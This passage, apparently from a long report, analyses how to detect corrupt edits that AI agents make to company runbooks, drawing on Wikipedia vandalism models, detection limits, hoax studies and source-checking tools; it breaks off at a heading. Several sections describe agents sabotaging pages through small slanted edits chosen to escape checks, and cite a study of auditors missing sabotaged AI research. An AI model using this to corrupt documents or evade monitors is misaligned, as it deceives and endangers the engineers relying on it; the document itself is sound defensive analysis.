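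The usual measure of such a model is AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen edit that editors reverted than to a randomly chosen edit that they didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The multilingual model reached 0.88, compared with 0.84 for the older ORES service. With thresholds low enough to catch 75% of the reverted edits, editors had reverted 28% of the edits the multilingual model flagged and 22% of those ORES flagged.

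Wikimedia also has a language-agnostic model, which can score edits on wikis outside those 47 languages. To set its thresholds, engineers treat reverted edits as bad and all others as good, then choose the score at which the model flags 15% of the good ones (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Run analysis to retrieve thresholds for high impact wikis*). Patrollers use these thresholds to filter the recent-changes list. The table is calculated from the counts in Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*, which cover edits from August 2024 onward.

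| Wikipedia edition | Threshold | Share of edits that editors reverted | Share of reverted edits above the threshold | Share of edits above the threshold that editors reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.560 | 4.0% | 80% | 18% |
| Japanese | 0.781 | 2.7% | 56% | 9% |
| Lithuanian | 0.352 | 4.5% | 97% | 23% |
| Malay | 0.943 | 7.6% | 30% | 14% |
| Urdu | 0.260 | 0.2% | 80% | 1% |

At about the same false positive rate, the same model found 97% of the reverted edits on one wiki and 30% on another. So a company can't assume that a detection rate published for Wikipedia will hold on its own pages.

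The German and Urdu results show the effect of the base rate. The model found 80% of the reverted edits on each wiki, but editors revert about one edit in 500 on Urdu Wikipedia and one in 25 on German Wikipedia. On Urdu Wikipedia the model flagged 126,258 edits, and editors had reverted only 1,219 of them. A patroller there would have to open about 100 flagged edits to find one that had been reverted.

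The scores are also poor estimates of probability. On Malay Wikipedia, editors reverted 14% of the edits that scored above 0.943. If the scores were accurate probabilities, editors would have reverted at least 94% of them. They may have missed some bad edits, but probably not enough to explain the gap. The scores are therefore better for ranking edits within one wiki than for estimating the risk of any one edit.

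Scores from different models aren't interchangeable. According to Wikimedia Phabricator (2025), a threshold of 0.975 on the language-agnostic model gives about the same error range as 0.87 on the multilingual one.

### Automoderator

Automoderator uses these models to revert edits without human approval. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, each community that adopts it sets its own threshold. For the multilingual model, administrators can choose any value from 0.85 to 1. Wikimedia Phabricator recommends starting high, for example at 0.99, and lowering the value as they learn how many good edits Automoderator reverts.

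A test on the Simple English Wikipedia shows why thresholds should start high. Engineers had estimated from Indonesian Wikipedia that a threshold of 0.87 would give an error rate of about 1%. They applied it to 4,508 Simple English edits from the last week of January 2026. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, Automoderator would have reverted an average of 83 edits a day, or about 580 in the week. Bots and people together had reverted only 509, so at least about 70 of Automoderator's reverts would have been of edits that nobody else had reverted. A Wikimedia staff member concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for that wiki.

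The same analysis gives a "false positive rate", meaning the share of a bot's reverts that somebody else undid, of 6.2% for the existing bot on Simple English Wikipedia and 1.7% for the one on Romanian Wikipedia. These rates can't be compared with ClueBot NG's 0.1%, which is the share of all good edits that it wrongly flags.

### Structured facts and written policies

Some newer systems make more use of what an edit changes. Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, stores facts as short statements, each made up of parts such as a country, the property "anthem" and the name of a song. In 2017 a vandal changed Bulgaria's anthem to the pop song "Despacito", and iPhones gave that answer to people who asked. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns each changed statement into text, so that one language model can assess both statements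 and ordinary descriptions. A second model then also takes into account information about the edit and the editor.

This system reached an AUC of 0.924. To find 99% of the reverted edits, patrollers would have to review 29% of all edits, compared with 55% with ORES. That would save Wikidata's volunteers a lot of work, but a company with 10,000 edits a month would still have 2,900 to read. The system was not yet in use when the paper appeared.

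"Despacito" is a fairly easy case because a language model's training data is likely to contain enough information to show that a recent pop song isn't a national anthem, but it doesn't contain how long a particular company's database takes to recover.

A general-purpose language model can also judge edits against written rules, without training on past reverts. Suleymanov and colleagues tested this on 100 edits. Their system of debating models judged 90 correctly when it had Wikipedia's vandalism policy to consult. A single model designed to follow written policies also judged 90 correctly, and a general model without that specialization judged 86 correctly. A difference of four edits is too small to establish that the specialized systems were better. The edits came from a 2010 collection and half of them were vandalism, so the results don't show how many false alarms such a system would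 raise on a live wiki. Newer and larger models may well do better.

Two of the vandalism verdicts that Suleymanov and colleagues quote are about unsourced additions. One addition is a redundant sentence about pawns in chess, and the other is a claim that a product is popular with a particular ethnic group, which the system called plausible but unverifiable. Like Magnus's fibs, these additions give a reviewer a reason to object that a changed waiting time would not. A company could write a stricter policy, such as requiring a source for any changed number, and a language model could apply it immediately. The model would then flag every unsourced change to a number, whether the new number was right or wrong.

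### What reverts teach a model

Most of these models learn from reverts because reverts are plentiful and free. Nobody has to label millions of edits by hand.

But many reverts don't indicate a bad edit. Before training the Wikidata model, Trokhymovych and colleagues removed cases in which people undid their own edits or reverted each other in a dispute. These made up about 57.7% of the edits originally labeled as reverted. A similar filter would be simple to build for a company wiki.

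The opposite error is harder to fix. If nobody notices a corrupt edit, the training data label it as sound. For edits with a given set of features, a model trained on reverts estimates

P(revert) = *c* × *n* + (1 − *c*) × *w*,

where *c* is the share of those edits that are corrupt, *n* is the chance that somebody notices and reverts a corrupt one, and *w* is the chance that somebody reverts a sound one. Suppose that 10% of inserted jokes and 10% of changed numbers are corrupt, and that nobody reverts sound edits. If patrollers notice 90% of the corrupt jokes but only 10% of the corrupt numbers, an accurate model will give the jokes a score of 0.09 and the numbers a score of 0.01. The two kinds of edit are equally likely to be corrupt, but a queue sorted by score will put the jokes far ahead.

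More data won't correct this, because the additional edits will have the same gap in their labels. The gap could grow if patrollers mostly read edits the software ranks highly, since their reverts become the next model's training data.

Tests that use reverts as the right answers have the same flaw, so they can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a wiki has 20 corrupt edits, and editors have reverted only the 10 obvious ones. A model that flags exactly those 10 will appear to have perfect detection and precision, although it misses half the corruption. A model that flags all 20 will appear to have only 50% precision, because the test counts the 10 subtle edits as false alarms.

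The Simple English test raised this question, because Automoderator's roughly 70 extra reverts could have been mistakes or bad edits that everyone had missed. The staff member who reviewed the result doubted that editors were missing many. That assumption is reasonable for open vandalism on a well-patrolled wiki, but it would be a poor one for wrong waiting times in runbooks.

Definitions can narrow the labels further. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Baseline* (2023) counted an edit as vandalism only if another editor reverted it within 24 hours and its author had no account or had made fewer than 25 edits. This definition is practical for estimating patrollers' workload, but it would exclude anything written by an established company agent.

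Expert labels don't depend on what patrollers happened to notice. For the Wikidata model, an experienced editor reviewed 1,000 edits and labeled each one "keep", "revert" or "uncertain". The model's AUC against these labels was 0.932, about the same as against reverts, which is good evidence that it had learned more than patrollers' habits. But the researchers left out the 245 edits the editor was unsure about, and subtle corruption is more likely to be among those than among the edits the editor could judge with confidence.

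### Five catches and a hundred false alarms

Even with perfect labels, most of the edits that a score flags for review can be sound. Suppose a company wiki gets 10,000 edits a month, 10 of them corrupt, and a model flags 50% of the corrupt edits and 1% of the sound ones. The review queue would then receive about 5 corrupt edits and 100 sound ones each month.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
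| Corrupt edits | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Sound edits | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 105 | about 9,895 | 10,000 |

Precision is 5 in 105, or just under 5%. If the software reverted everything it flagged, it would undo about 20 good edits for each bad one, and people would soon turn it off.

The same model is more useful for filling a review queue than its precision of 5% suggests. A reviewer reads 105 edits instead of 10,000, and each one is almost 50 times as likely to be corrupt as an edit picked at random. But the reviewer must still recognize each corrupt edit among about 20 harmless ones. If the reviewer recognizes half of the 5 corrupt edits in the queue, the company fixes two or three of its 10 corrupt edits.

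Catching all 10 corrupt edits would raise precision only to about 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% and still catching 5 would raise it to about 33%. Systems that look accurate on balanced test sets can do badly on this wiki. A system that catches 90% of corrupt edits and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones would be right 90% of the time on a test set that is half corrupt. On this wiki, it would flag 9 corrupt edits and 999 sound ones, for a precision below 1%.

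The base rate of 10 in 10,000 is an assumption, and it may be much too low for some kinds of work. If agents that merge long runbooks corrupt 2% of the pages they edit, then 200 of 10,000 such edits are corrupt. The original model would flag 100 of the corrupt edits and 98 of the sound ones, so about half of its alarms would be correct. A company may therefore get more from a score by applying it to the jobs that agents do badly instead of to the whole wiki.

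### When the editor is an approved agent

These examples assume that a model can catch half of a company's corrupt edits. Models trained on Wikipedia would probably do worse, because they depend on signals that an approved agent doesn't give.

| Signal | What it indicates on Wikipedia | What it indicates about a company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| No login | Editors revert these edits about eight times as often as those of registered users | Nothing, because the agent always logs in |
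| New account or few edits | The editor may not know or care about the rules | Nothing after the first weeks, because the agent soon has thousands of edits |
| Earlier warnings and reverts | The editor may do it again | Little, if nobody has been checking the agent's edits |
| Profanity and insults | The edit is probably vandalism | Almost nothing, because agents rarely write them on a work wiki |
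| Fast editing and no discussion | The account may belong to a vandal | Nothing, if the agent makes all its edits this way |

A signal can help rank edits only if it differs between them. When one agent makes all the edits, every feature that describes the account has the same value for the corrupt edits as for the sound ones. Fast editing might lead VEWS to flag the agent, but the flag would apply equally to all of the agent's edits.

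In the multilingual model for Wikipedia, the most influential of the 137 features is whether the editor has an account. Used alone, that feature gives an AUC of 0.75. Wikimedia has begun to replace visible internet addresses with temporary accounts on some wikis, but its models treat editors with temporary accounts as unregistered, so the feature remains useful, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate the impact of temporary accounts on automoderator*.

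Trokhymovych and colleagues also tested their multilingual model without features that describe the editor. AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.84, and precision at 75% detection fell from 28% to 20%. The drop would probably be larger in a company's knowledge base. The test edits still came from Wikipedia's usual mix of people, including vandals whose insults the language model could recognize, and most of those insults would be missing from a company's edits.

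The text-based parts of the model give some idea of what would remain. Using only the language model's text scores, the researchers got an AUC of about 0.74 for inserted and changed text and 0.66 for deleted text. It is discouraging that deletions were the hardest to judge, because an agent could corrupt a runbook by removing the exception about not switching to a standby copy that is too far behind. These figures, too, come from Wikipedia's mix of vandalism and ordinary mistakes.

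The researchers excluded bot edits from the multilingual model's data, partly because editors revert them less often. For the Wikidata model, they kept only edits people made through the site's own interface. Both choices make sense for finding human vandals, but they leave the models untested on software edits, which a company most needs to check.

A faulty agent with thousands of edits and hardly any warnings would probably qualify for ClueBot NG's exemption, so the bot would not revert its edits, whatever their score. A company that adapts such a tool should remove that exemption for agents. It should still keep the account signals to detect other threats, such as a stolen employee login that is suddenly used differently or a crowd of new accounts like the one on DseWiki.

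A company could also train a model on its own agents' edits, labeled by engineers who know the systems. That would deal with the missing account signals and some of the label problem, but even an ideal model can't tell a right number from a wrong one if nothing in the edit distinguishes them.

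## Why some corrupt edits cannot be recognized from the edit alone

Suppose two companies have the same runbook, and an agent at each changes the wait before a database switch from 15 minutes to 5, with the edit summary "update failover timing". At one company, engineers have just installed a database that recovers within three minutes if it recovers at all, so the shorter wait is right. At the other, nothing has changed, so the shorter wait is wrong. The diffs are identical, so any program that reads only the diff has to give them the same score.

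Most corrupt edits are not identical to any sound edit, but the overall difference between the two groups sets a mathematical limit on how well any check can tell them apart.

### The limit on any check

A checker may see only the diff, or may also see the rest of the page, the account name and the time of the edit. The checker's prior knowledge also counts, so an engineer who remembers the outage review has more information than a stranger who reads the same diff.

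The check uses that information to flag some edits and pass others. Let *B* be the set of edits it would flag, *P* the distribution of corrupt edits and *Q* the distribution of sound ones. Then the detection rate is *d* = *P*(*B*) and the false positive rate is *f* = *Q*(*B*).

The last ingredient is a measure of how different the two groups look. Take any set of edits, and compare the share of corrupt edits that fall in it with the share of sound edits that do. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any set can produce. In the notation of Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, it is

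TV(*P*, *Q*) = sup |*P*(*B*) − *Q*(*B*)|,

where "sup" means the largest value over all possible sets *B*. The distance is 0 if corrupt and sound edits look exactly alike as groups, and 1 if they never overlap.

The limit follows immediately. The detection rate minus the false positive rate is the gap for one particular set, and it can't be larger than the largest gap, so

*d* − *f* ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

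If the total variation distance between the distributions of sound and corrupt edits is 0.05, a check that wrongly flags 1% of sound edits can catch at most 6% of corrupt ones, because the share it catches can't exceed the share it wrongly flags plus that distance. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same bound to telling AI-written text from human writing.

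A made-up example shows how the distance works. Suppose a check can see only what kind of change an edit makes.

| What the edit does | Share of corrupt edits | Share of sound edits |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers a number | 30% | 27% |
| Raises a number | 25% | 26% |
| Deletes a phrase | 25% | 23% |
| Rewords a sentence | 20% | 24% |

Flagging lowered numbers and deleted phrases, the two kinds of change more common among corrupt edits than sound ones, produces the largest gap. This check catches 55% of corrupt edits and wrongly flags 50% of sound ones, so the distance is 0.05.

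Nobody would use a check that flags half of all sound edits. Flagging a random sample of about one in 27 of the lowered numbers would keep false positives to 1%, but it would catch only 1.1% of corrupt edits. The 6% is an upper limit that many checks won't approach. A check could reach it if the whole difference between corrupt and sound edits came from one rare clue, such as a phrase that appears in 6% of corrupt edits and 1% of sound ones.

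The distance (TV) also limits how often a check can be right. When the two kinds of item are equally common, the best possible rule classifies a share (1 + TV)/2 of them correctly, as Avital and colleagues note. For a distance of 0.05, that is 52.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A more capable model can get closer to the limit but can't exceed it with the same information. More information can raise the limit but never lowers it, because a check doesn't have to use the extra information.

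### How similar corrupt and sound edits are

The math is sound, but the 0.05 is an assumption. Measuring the real distance for a company wiki would be difficult because it would require a large sample of corrupt edits, including ones nobody has found.

Published results give a rough idea for Wikipedia. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a related limit on AUC, the usual measure of how well a model ranks bad items above good ones:

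AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With a distance of 0.05, no model could have an AUC above about 0.55. Wikimedia's multilingual revert-risk model reached 0.84 even without information about the editor, which is possible only if the distance is at least 0.43. So the edits that Wikipedia's editors revert differ substantially from the rest. But many of them contain insults or nonsense, and somebody noticed all of them.

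An overall distance can also hide a group of corrupt edits that no check can distinguish from sound ones. Suppose 40% of corrupt edits contain a clue that never appears in sound edits, such as a command that doesn't exist, and the other 60% look exactly like sound edits. The distance is 0.40, and a check with a 1% false positive rate could catch 40.6% of corrupt edits, because it would catch all the edits with the clue and 1% of the others. If the company then switched to an agent that didn't invent commands, the same check would catch only 1% of corrupt edits, even though the agent made fewer errors.

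Similar style doesn't show that the distance is small. *HOAXPEDIA* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) compared 311 hoax articles from Wikipedia with real articles on similar topics. The median sentence length was 22.0 words for the hoaxes and 21.2 for the real articles, and a standard readability formula gave school grades of 9.5 and 9.4. Yet a language model that read the full articles reached an F1 score of 0.8 at finding the hoaxes (F1 combines precision and detection rate, and 1 is perfect), so the text evidently contained clues that the averages didn't show.

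A program that used only the times of each article's edits also did well, with an F1 score of 0.88 when there were two real articles for every hoax and 0.80 when there were a hundred. But activity on the hoaxes was concentrated at the beginning and end of their lives, and Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke attribute the activity at the end to discussions about deleting them. The program could therefore have been recognizing hoaxes that editors had already found, which wouldn't help with a new edit.

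A model checking a hoax article also has hundreds of words in which to find a clue, while the change from 15 to 5 affects one number. The distance for such an edit could plausibly be close to zero if agents often update waiting times for good reasons. A deleted warning is probably easier to spot. If sound edits to runbooks hardly ever remove the words "do not", a rule that flags every such removal could catch many corrupt deletions with few false alarms. Because the distance depends on the kind of edit, a deliberate editor can choose one where it is small.

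Better training data would help a detector only when the edit itself contains enough information to show that it is corrupt. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a detector usually can't learn to recognize false statements from correct examples alone, but that this becomes possible with examples labeled as false. This is a good reason for a company to keep the corrupt edits it finds. But the proof concerns a fixed collection of correct statements, whereas an instruction like "wait 15 minutes" can be correct in March and wrong in June. Labels from March can teach a model which edits tend to be wrong, but they contain no information about the database that engineers replaced in May.

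### Using an agent's whole history

Checks don't have to judge each edit separately. An agent might make 20 edits in a morning, and small differences could add up.

Suppose one agent makes only corrupt edits and another makes only sound ones, each edit is independent of the others, and the distance for a single edit is 0.05. It is then possible to pair the two agents' edits so that each pair looks identical 95% of the time. All 20 pairs look identical with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and in those cases no check can tell the agents apart. The distance between the two histories is therefore at most

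1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

*On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) contains a rule that gives the same result. If the distances for two independent edits are *a* and *b*, the distance for the pair is at most *a* + *b* − *ab*. Two edits at 0.05 therefore give at most 0.0975, and 20 give at most 0.64. With 1% false positives, a check of whole 20-edit histories could catch at most 65% of corrupt agents, while a check of single edits could catch at most 6% of corrupt edits.

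This is a best case. Avital and colleagues explain that the distance for a combination can't be estimated from the separate distances, because it also depends on whether the difference comes from a few strong clues or many weak ones.

| How the corrupt agent differs from a sound one | Distance over 20 edits |
|---|---|
| In 5% of its edits, it makes a telltale mistake that a sound agent never makes | 0.64 |
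| It lowers a number in 52.5% of its edits and raises one in the rest, while a sound agent lowers one in 47.5% | about 0.18 |
| One of its 20 edits is corrupt, and nobody knows which | at most 0.05 |

In the first row, a single telltale mistake identifies the agent, and a history of 20 edits has a 64% chance of containing at least one. In the second row, the distance for each edit is still 0.05, but no single edit is strong evidence. One of Kontorovich's results limits the distance for 20 such edits to 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22, and the exact figure is lower. With such weak evidence, the distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of edits, so doubling it takes about four times as many edits.

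The third row is the most realistic for a company. The 0.64 figure applies when every edit by the bad agent is corrupt, but an approved agent that occasionally misreads a source makes mostly sound edits. If only one of the 20 edits is corrupt, the other 19 don't help detect it, and the limit is the same as for a single edit.

Chakraborty and colleagues are optimistic about combining samples, and they have good reason to be for problems such as deciding whether a social media account belongs to a bot, because all of a bot's posts come from a machine. In one test with text from GPT-2, an old model, a simple detector's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same kind of author instead of one. They also estimate that the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources being compared. At a distance of 0.05, the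 company would need hundreds of edits to judge whether the agent is bad, and it still wouldn't know which edits are wrong.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. An agent that makes 20 edits after reading one outdated design document may repeat the same mistake 20 times. Chakraborty and colleagues find that related samples like these provide less information than independent ones, so a check needs more of them.

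But related edits can sometimes reveal more together than independent edits could. If an agent softens a runbook's warnings in ten small edits, the distance for any one edit could be close to zero. A sound agent making ten small edits to the warnings would probably strengthen some and soften others, so the ten together could still reveal the corruption. The 0.64 limit doesn't apply because the edits aren't independent. Edit histories are therefore more useful for finding a consistent slant than for finding one wrong number among many good edits.

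### People, hoaxes and information from elsewhere

Kumar and colleagues tested how well people can tell hoax Wikipedia articles from real ones. They chose 64 hoaxes that had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. They then found 64 real articles of similar length and appearance and made 320 pairs, each with one hoax and one real article. Ten people judged each pair, knowing that one article was a hoax but not being allowed to search the web or follow links.

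People shown a hoax article and a real one picked the hoax 66% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Some hoaxes were much harder to spot than others. People correctly identified "Mama Mo Yeah" in 96% of its pairs, but "TV5 (Malaysia)" in only 33%, which is worse than guessing. They tended to suspect the shorter article with fewer links, although in these pairs the hoax was usually the longer one.

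A classifier picked the hoax in 86% of the same pairs. It had information that the people didn't, including the article creator's earlier edits, how often other articles had mentioned the subject, and how the pages the article linked to were linked to each other. When the researchers restricted the classifier to the article's appearance, its accuracy fell to 47%, about the same as guessing. This was expected because they had matched the articles on appearance.

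The text contained some clues despite the 47% result, since people who read the same text did better than chance. They could consider whether the story was believable, while the restricted classifier used only features such as length and the number of links. Information from outside the article raised the classifier's performance from chance level to above that of the human readers.

The classifier also found hoaxes that Wikipedia's editors had missed. When Kumar and colleagues ran it on Wikipedia's edit history, it flagged an article about "Steve Moertel", supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo. An editor confirmed the hoax and deleted the article 6 years and 11 months after it first appeared.

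A company can't expect the same improvement from the same information. Only about 3% of the real articles came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with 25% of successful hoaxes and 60% of the hoaxes that patrollers caught. But account age can't separate an approved agent's good edits from its bad ones. Mentions on other pages are more promising, because a second runbook may still list the wait as 15 minutes.

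The human test was also easier than patrolling in one respect, because people knew that exactly one of the two articles was false. A patroller sees one edit at a time, and most edits are sound. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that auditors barely did better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research, even though they had far more material to examine than a patroller does.

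### Why detecting AI-written text doesn't solve the problem

Software that detects AI-written text is poorly suited to catching bad edits by agents, because it estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a passage, and either could have written something false.

Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) tested detectors of machine-written text on realistic Wikipedia editing in *WETBench*. They had language models write new paragraphs, summarize articles and rewrite biased sentences in a neutral tone, then mixed the results with text that people had written before ChatGPT's release. Detectors trained on this kind of text were right 78% of the time on average, and detectors without such training were right 58% of the time. The test scored detectors on whether they recognized machine-written text, regardless of whether the text was accurate.

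An extended version of the benchmark, *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), found that average detection accuracy on such tasks was 10% to 40% lower than on earlier tests, in which models mostly wrote whole articles from a short prompt. A model that summarizes an existing article has less freedom, so its text more closely resembles a person's. The distance argument therefore applies to authorship too. Agents that maintain wikis mostly do such constrained work, so their text should be among the hardest to identify.

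Some newer detectors score individual words. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to estimate which words in a text an AI has edited and how heavily. Without seeing the earlier version of the text, the model gave edited words higher scores than unedited ones 88.5% of the time. That could help a teacher who has only a student's final essay, but on a wiki, the diff already shows which words changed and the page history shows which account changed them.

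MixDetect's measure of how heavily a word was edited is also a poor guide to harm. In the training data, a replacement counts as a light edit if the new word has a similar meaning in context to the old one. Changing 15 to 5 would probably count as light, while a harmless added adjective would get the highest score. Deleted words get no score because they aren't in the final text. If an agent deleted the exception under which operators must not switch to an outdated standby copy, the model would have no words to mark.

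Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would do little to identify corrupt edits where agents do most of the writing. Suppose agents make 9,500 of a wiki's 10,000 edits, people make the rest, and 1% of each group's edits are corrupt. Flagging every agent edit would catch 95% of the corrupt edits but also wrongly flag 95% of the sound ones, which is no better than flagging edits at random. If agents' edits were twice as likely to be corrupt as people's, the share of corrupt edits flagged would still exceed the share of sound edits flagged by less than three percentage points.

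AI authorship can be a useful warning sign where AI-written text is unusual. Wiki Education, whose programs bring in about 19% of the English Wikipedia's new active editors, examined articles that the commercial detector Pangram had flagged as AI-written. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of them failed verification, meaning that they contained plausible sentences citing real, relevant sources that didn't support them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

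That figure alone doesn't show how much worse the flagged articles were than the others, and an unsupported sentence may still be true. But the figure is a good reason to check flagged articles first. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a follow-up six months later, Wiki Education says it uses Pangram to choose which text needs more attention and does not treat a flag as proof that an AI wrote it. People, not the detector, found the unsupported sentences by reading the cited sources.

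## Checking an edit against evidence outside it

When agents at two companies make the same edit to the same runbook, nobody can tell from the diffs which edit is right. An engineer could find out in minutes by checking each company's outage records. Using evidence from outside the edit can therefore catch corruption that no check of the edit alone could.

A reviewer or a program can read the source a page cites, compare the page with the code or settings of the system it describes, run the documented steps on a test copy of that system, or search the knowledge base for pages that disagree. The table applies these checks to the five changes to the database runbook. Only the 15-minute wait has a cited source.

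| Change | Cited source | Code or live settings | Test run | Contradiction search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait cut from 15 minutes to 5 | Catches it if the outage review gives 15 | Misses it, because the wait is an instruction to people | Catches it if the test outage is realistic | Catches it if another page still lists 15 |
| Exception about an outdated standby deleted | Misses it | Catches it if the switching script enforces the limit | Catches it if the test standby is behind | Probably misses it |
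| Restart sentence moved to the end | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the tester continues after a failed switch | Misses it |
| Outage review replaced by a chat message | Catches it if the message doesn't support 15 | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Ten edits that soften the warning | Misses it | May catch it if the script enforces the limit | Misses it | May catch it if another page keeps the strict rule |

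Each check misses at least two of the changes, but for every change there is at least one check that could catch it.

### Comparing a claim with its cited source

A program can check an edit automatically by picking out the changed claim, fetching the source cited for it, and using a language model to judge whether the source supports the claim. If the runbook now gives 5 minutes but the cited outage review recommends 15, the edit fails the check.

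In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a Wikimedia researcher tried this on 300 Wikipedia edits from December 2025 that seemed to add a citation. Eight were no longer available. For another 41, the program couldn't extract a claim with a link, most often because the source was a book or similar. Of the remaining 251 sources, 46 returned an error, usually because the site blocked the request, and 13 never responded. Some pages that loaded showed only a paywall or an abstract. The program produced no verdict on almost half the citations.

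A company would have less trouble with blocked websites, because most of its sources are its own documents. But a checking program may not have permission to read private chats, and some claims come from phone calls that nobody wrote down.

Even a person who has the source often can't give a simple yes or no on whether it supports the claim. The researcher read the sources for 51 of the claims, all added by people with fewer than ten edits. About 30% of the sources fully supported the claim, 25% supported part of it and 25% didn't support it. The others were in foreign languages or unavailable. A typical claim had four or five parts. For example, one claim was that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989, and a source could confirm the signing without giving the year. For a runbook, the number needs its own check, because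 a source that only recommends waiting would partly support any number.

An unsupported claim can still be true. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) examined 1,500 articles and found that a sizable fraction of claims in sentences with citations had no support in the publicly accessible sources cited. A company that checked every sentence on its wiki would probably get a long list of old, poorly cited sentences, most of them true. Checking only the claims that an edit changes would shorten the list.

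Published accuracy figures for this kind of check are rough. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*, a volunteer who built a checking tool reports that Claude did best, with a true negative rate of about 70% and "less than 15% of false positives". These can't both be standard measures, because a true negative rate of 70% means a false positive rate of 30%. The figures plausibly mean that Claude caught about 70% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged less than 15% of supported ones.

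On that reading, the check would work well for newcomers' edits but badly for a wiki in good condition. If sources fail to support 25% of the claims, about 61% of the flags are correct. If they fail to support 2%, only about 9% of the flags are correct. At the 2% rate, with 10,000 edits a month, the check would catch 140 of 200 unsupported claims and raise 1,470 false alarms. A reviewer spending two minutes on each of the 1,610 flags would need more than 50 hours a month.

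The model costs much less than the reviewer. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify citations, puts a single call to a language model at a few cents per reference and a rule-based check at a fraction of a cent. At two cents each, 10,000 model calls would cost $200. Running the model as an agent multiplies its cost by two to five without a proportional gain in accuracy. *HALLMARK* concludes that language models are worth using mainly where errors are common or where people filter the results.

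Mistakes can also arise before the model judges anything. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that checks the references in scientific manuscripts. In its tests, the tool found every claim that needed checking, but linked only 86% of claims to the right reference. The model would judge the other 14% against the wrong source, however good its judgment. Finding the claims and judging them took at most 6.3 minutes per paper.

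Requiring an exact quotation makes the check stricter. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a rule under which every quantitative claim in a set of criteria must match a verbatim quotation from its source, and software blocks publication until all of them do. In the project's own first draft, 5 of 15 claims failed. The source contradicted one, and the other four were broader than the evidence. The sample is small, but the author was careful, had read the sources, and had no deadline.

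The quotation matters because an agent can attach a plausible citation to a statement it got elsewhere. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a study by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that searches for documents before it answers and found that its decision to cite a passage was separable from whether the statement had come from that passage. If an agent had to quote the words "15 minutes" from the outage review, it could not easily cite the review for a figure of 5. The rule wouldn't stop an agent from moving the restart sentence, because the moved sentence would still match the original exactly.

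### Comparing a page with code and settings

For each statement on the page about how a system behaves, a program finds the file or setting that controls that behavior and compares the two. If the script that switches databases will not run when the standby is more than 60 seconds behind, the program can check whether the runbook gives the same limit. It can also repeat the comparison every night to find pages that became outdated without an edit.

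A mismatch between the page and the script doesn't show which one is wrong. If an agent can edit both, agreement isn't conclusive either, because the agent may have made the same mistake in each.

Checking each statement on a page against the system also misses deletions, because a deleted sentence leaves nothing to check. Listing what the page must tell its readers, then looking for each item, helps catch them. Liu and colleagues graded agents' documentation edits this way. They prepared an average of 16 criteria, most of them pass-or-fail, for each of the 205 cases that needed an edit. For example, if a change let Helm, a tool for installing software, accept several documents in one settings file, one criterion could require the new text to explain that Helm reads the documents in order, and another could require it to explain that later values override earlier ones.

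A model that applied such criteria agreed with human graders on 310 of 330 judgments, or 93.9%. One of the researchers reviewed and settled disagreements in the human grades, so the figure may be somewhat too high. In DELEGATE-52, models did much worse when they had to judge how well edits had preserved a whole document. The two results use different measures, but a narrow question is probably easier for a model than a general comparison.

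Preparing the criteria took a lot of work. One model researched each case, a model from another family audited the result, and the two debated their disagreements. A company could do this only for its most dangerous runbooks. A criterion such as "tells the operator not to switch if the standby is more than 60 seconds behind" would catch the deleted exception. It should also catch the ten softening edits once they had changed "do not switch" to "avoid switching". The agent that maintains the runbook shouldn't be able to edit the criteria.

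### Running the documented steps

In a test run, a tester builds a copy of the system, causes a fault, follows the page exactly and compares the result with what should have happened. CAVE-Bench similarly replayed 60 connections to a website with and without the setting an agent had removed. A test run doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the text, and it is the only one of the four checks likely to catch the moved restart sentence. A tester who restarted the old main copy after the switch would find two databases accepting orders.

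A bad page can pass an easy test, though. A test database with a few hundred orders may recover in two minutes, which would make a 5-minute wait seem longer than necessary. Its standby will rarely be behind, so the procedure will also work without the deleted exception. The test has to recreate the conditions that the warnings are for, and the new version may no longer mention those conditions, so it is better to design the test from the old version, then run both versions through the same faults and compare the results.

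Some instructions don't suit a test run. A phone number can be tested by calling the engineer at night, but engineers dislike this. Running an unreviewed command is risky if the test system shares passwords or storage with the live one.

### Searching for contradictions

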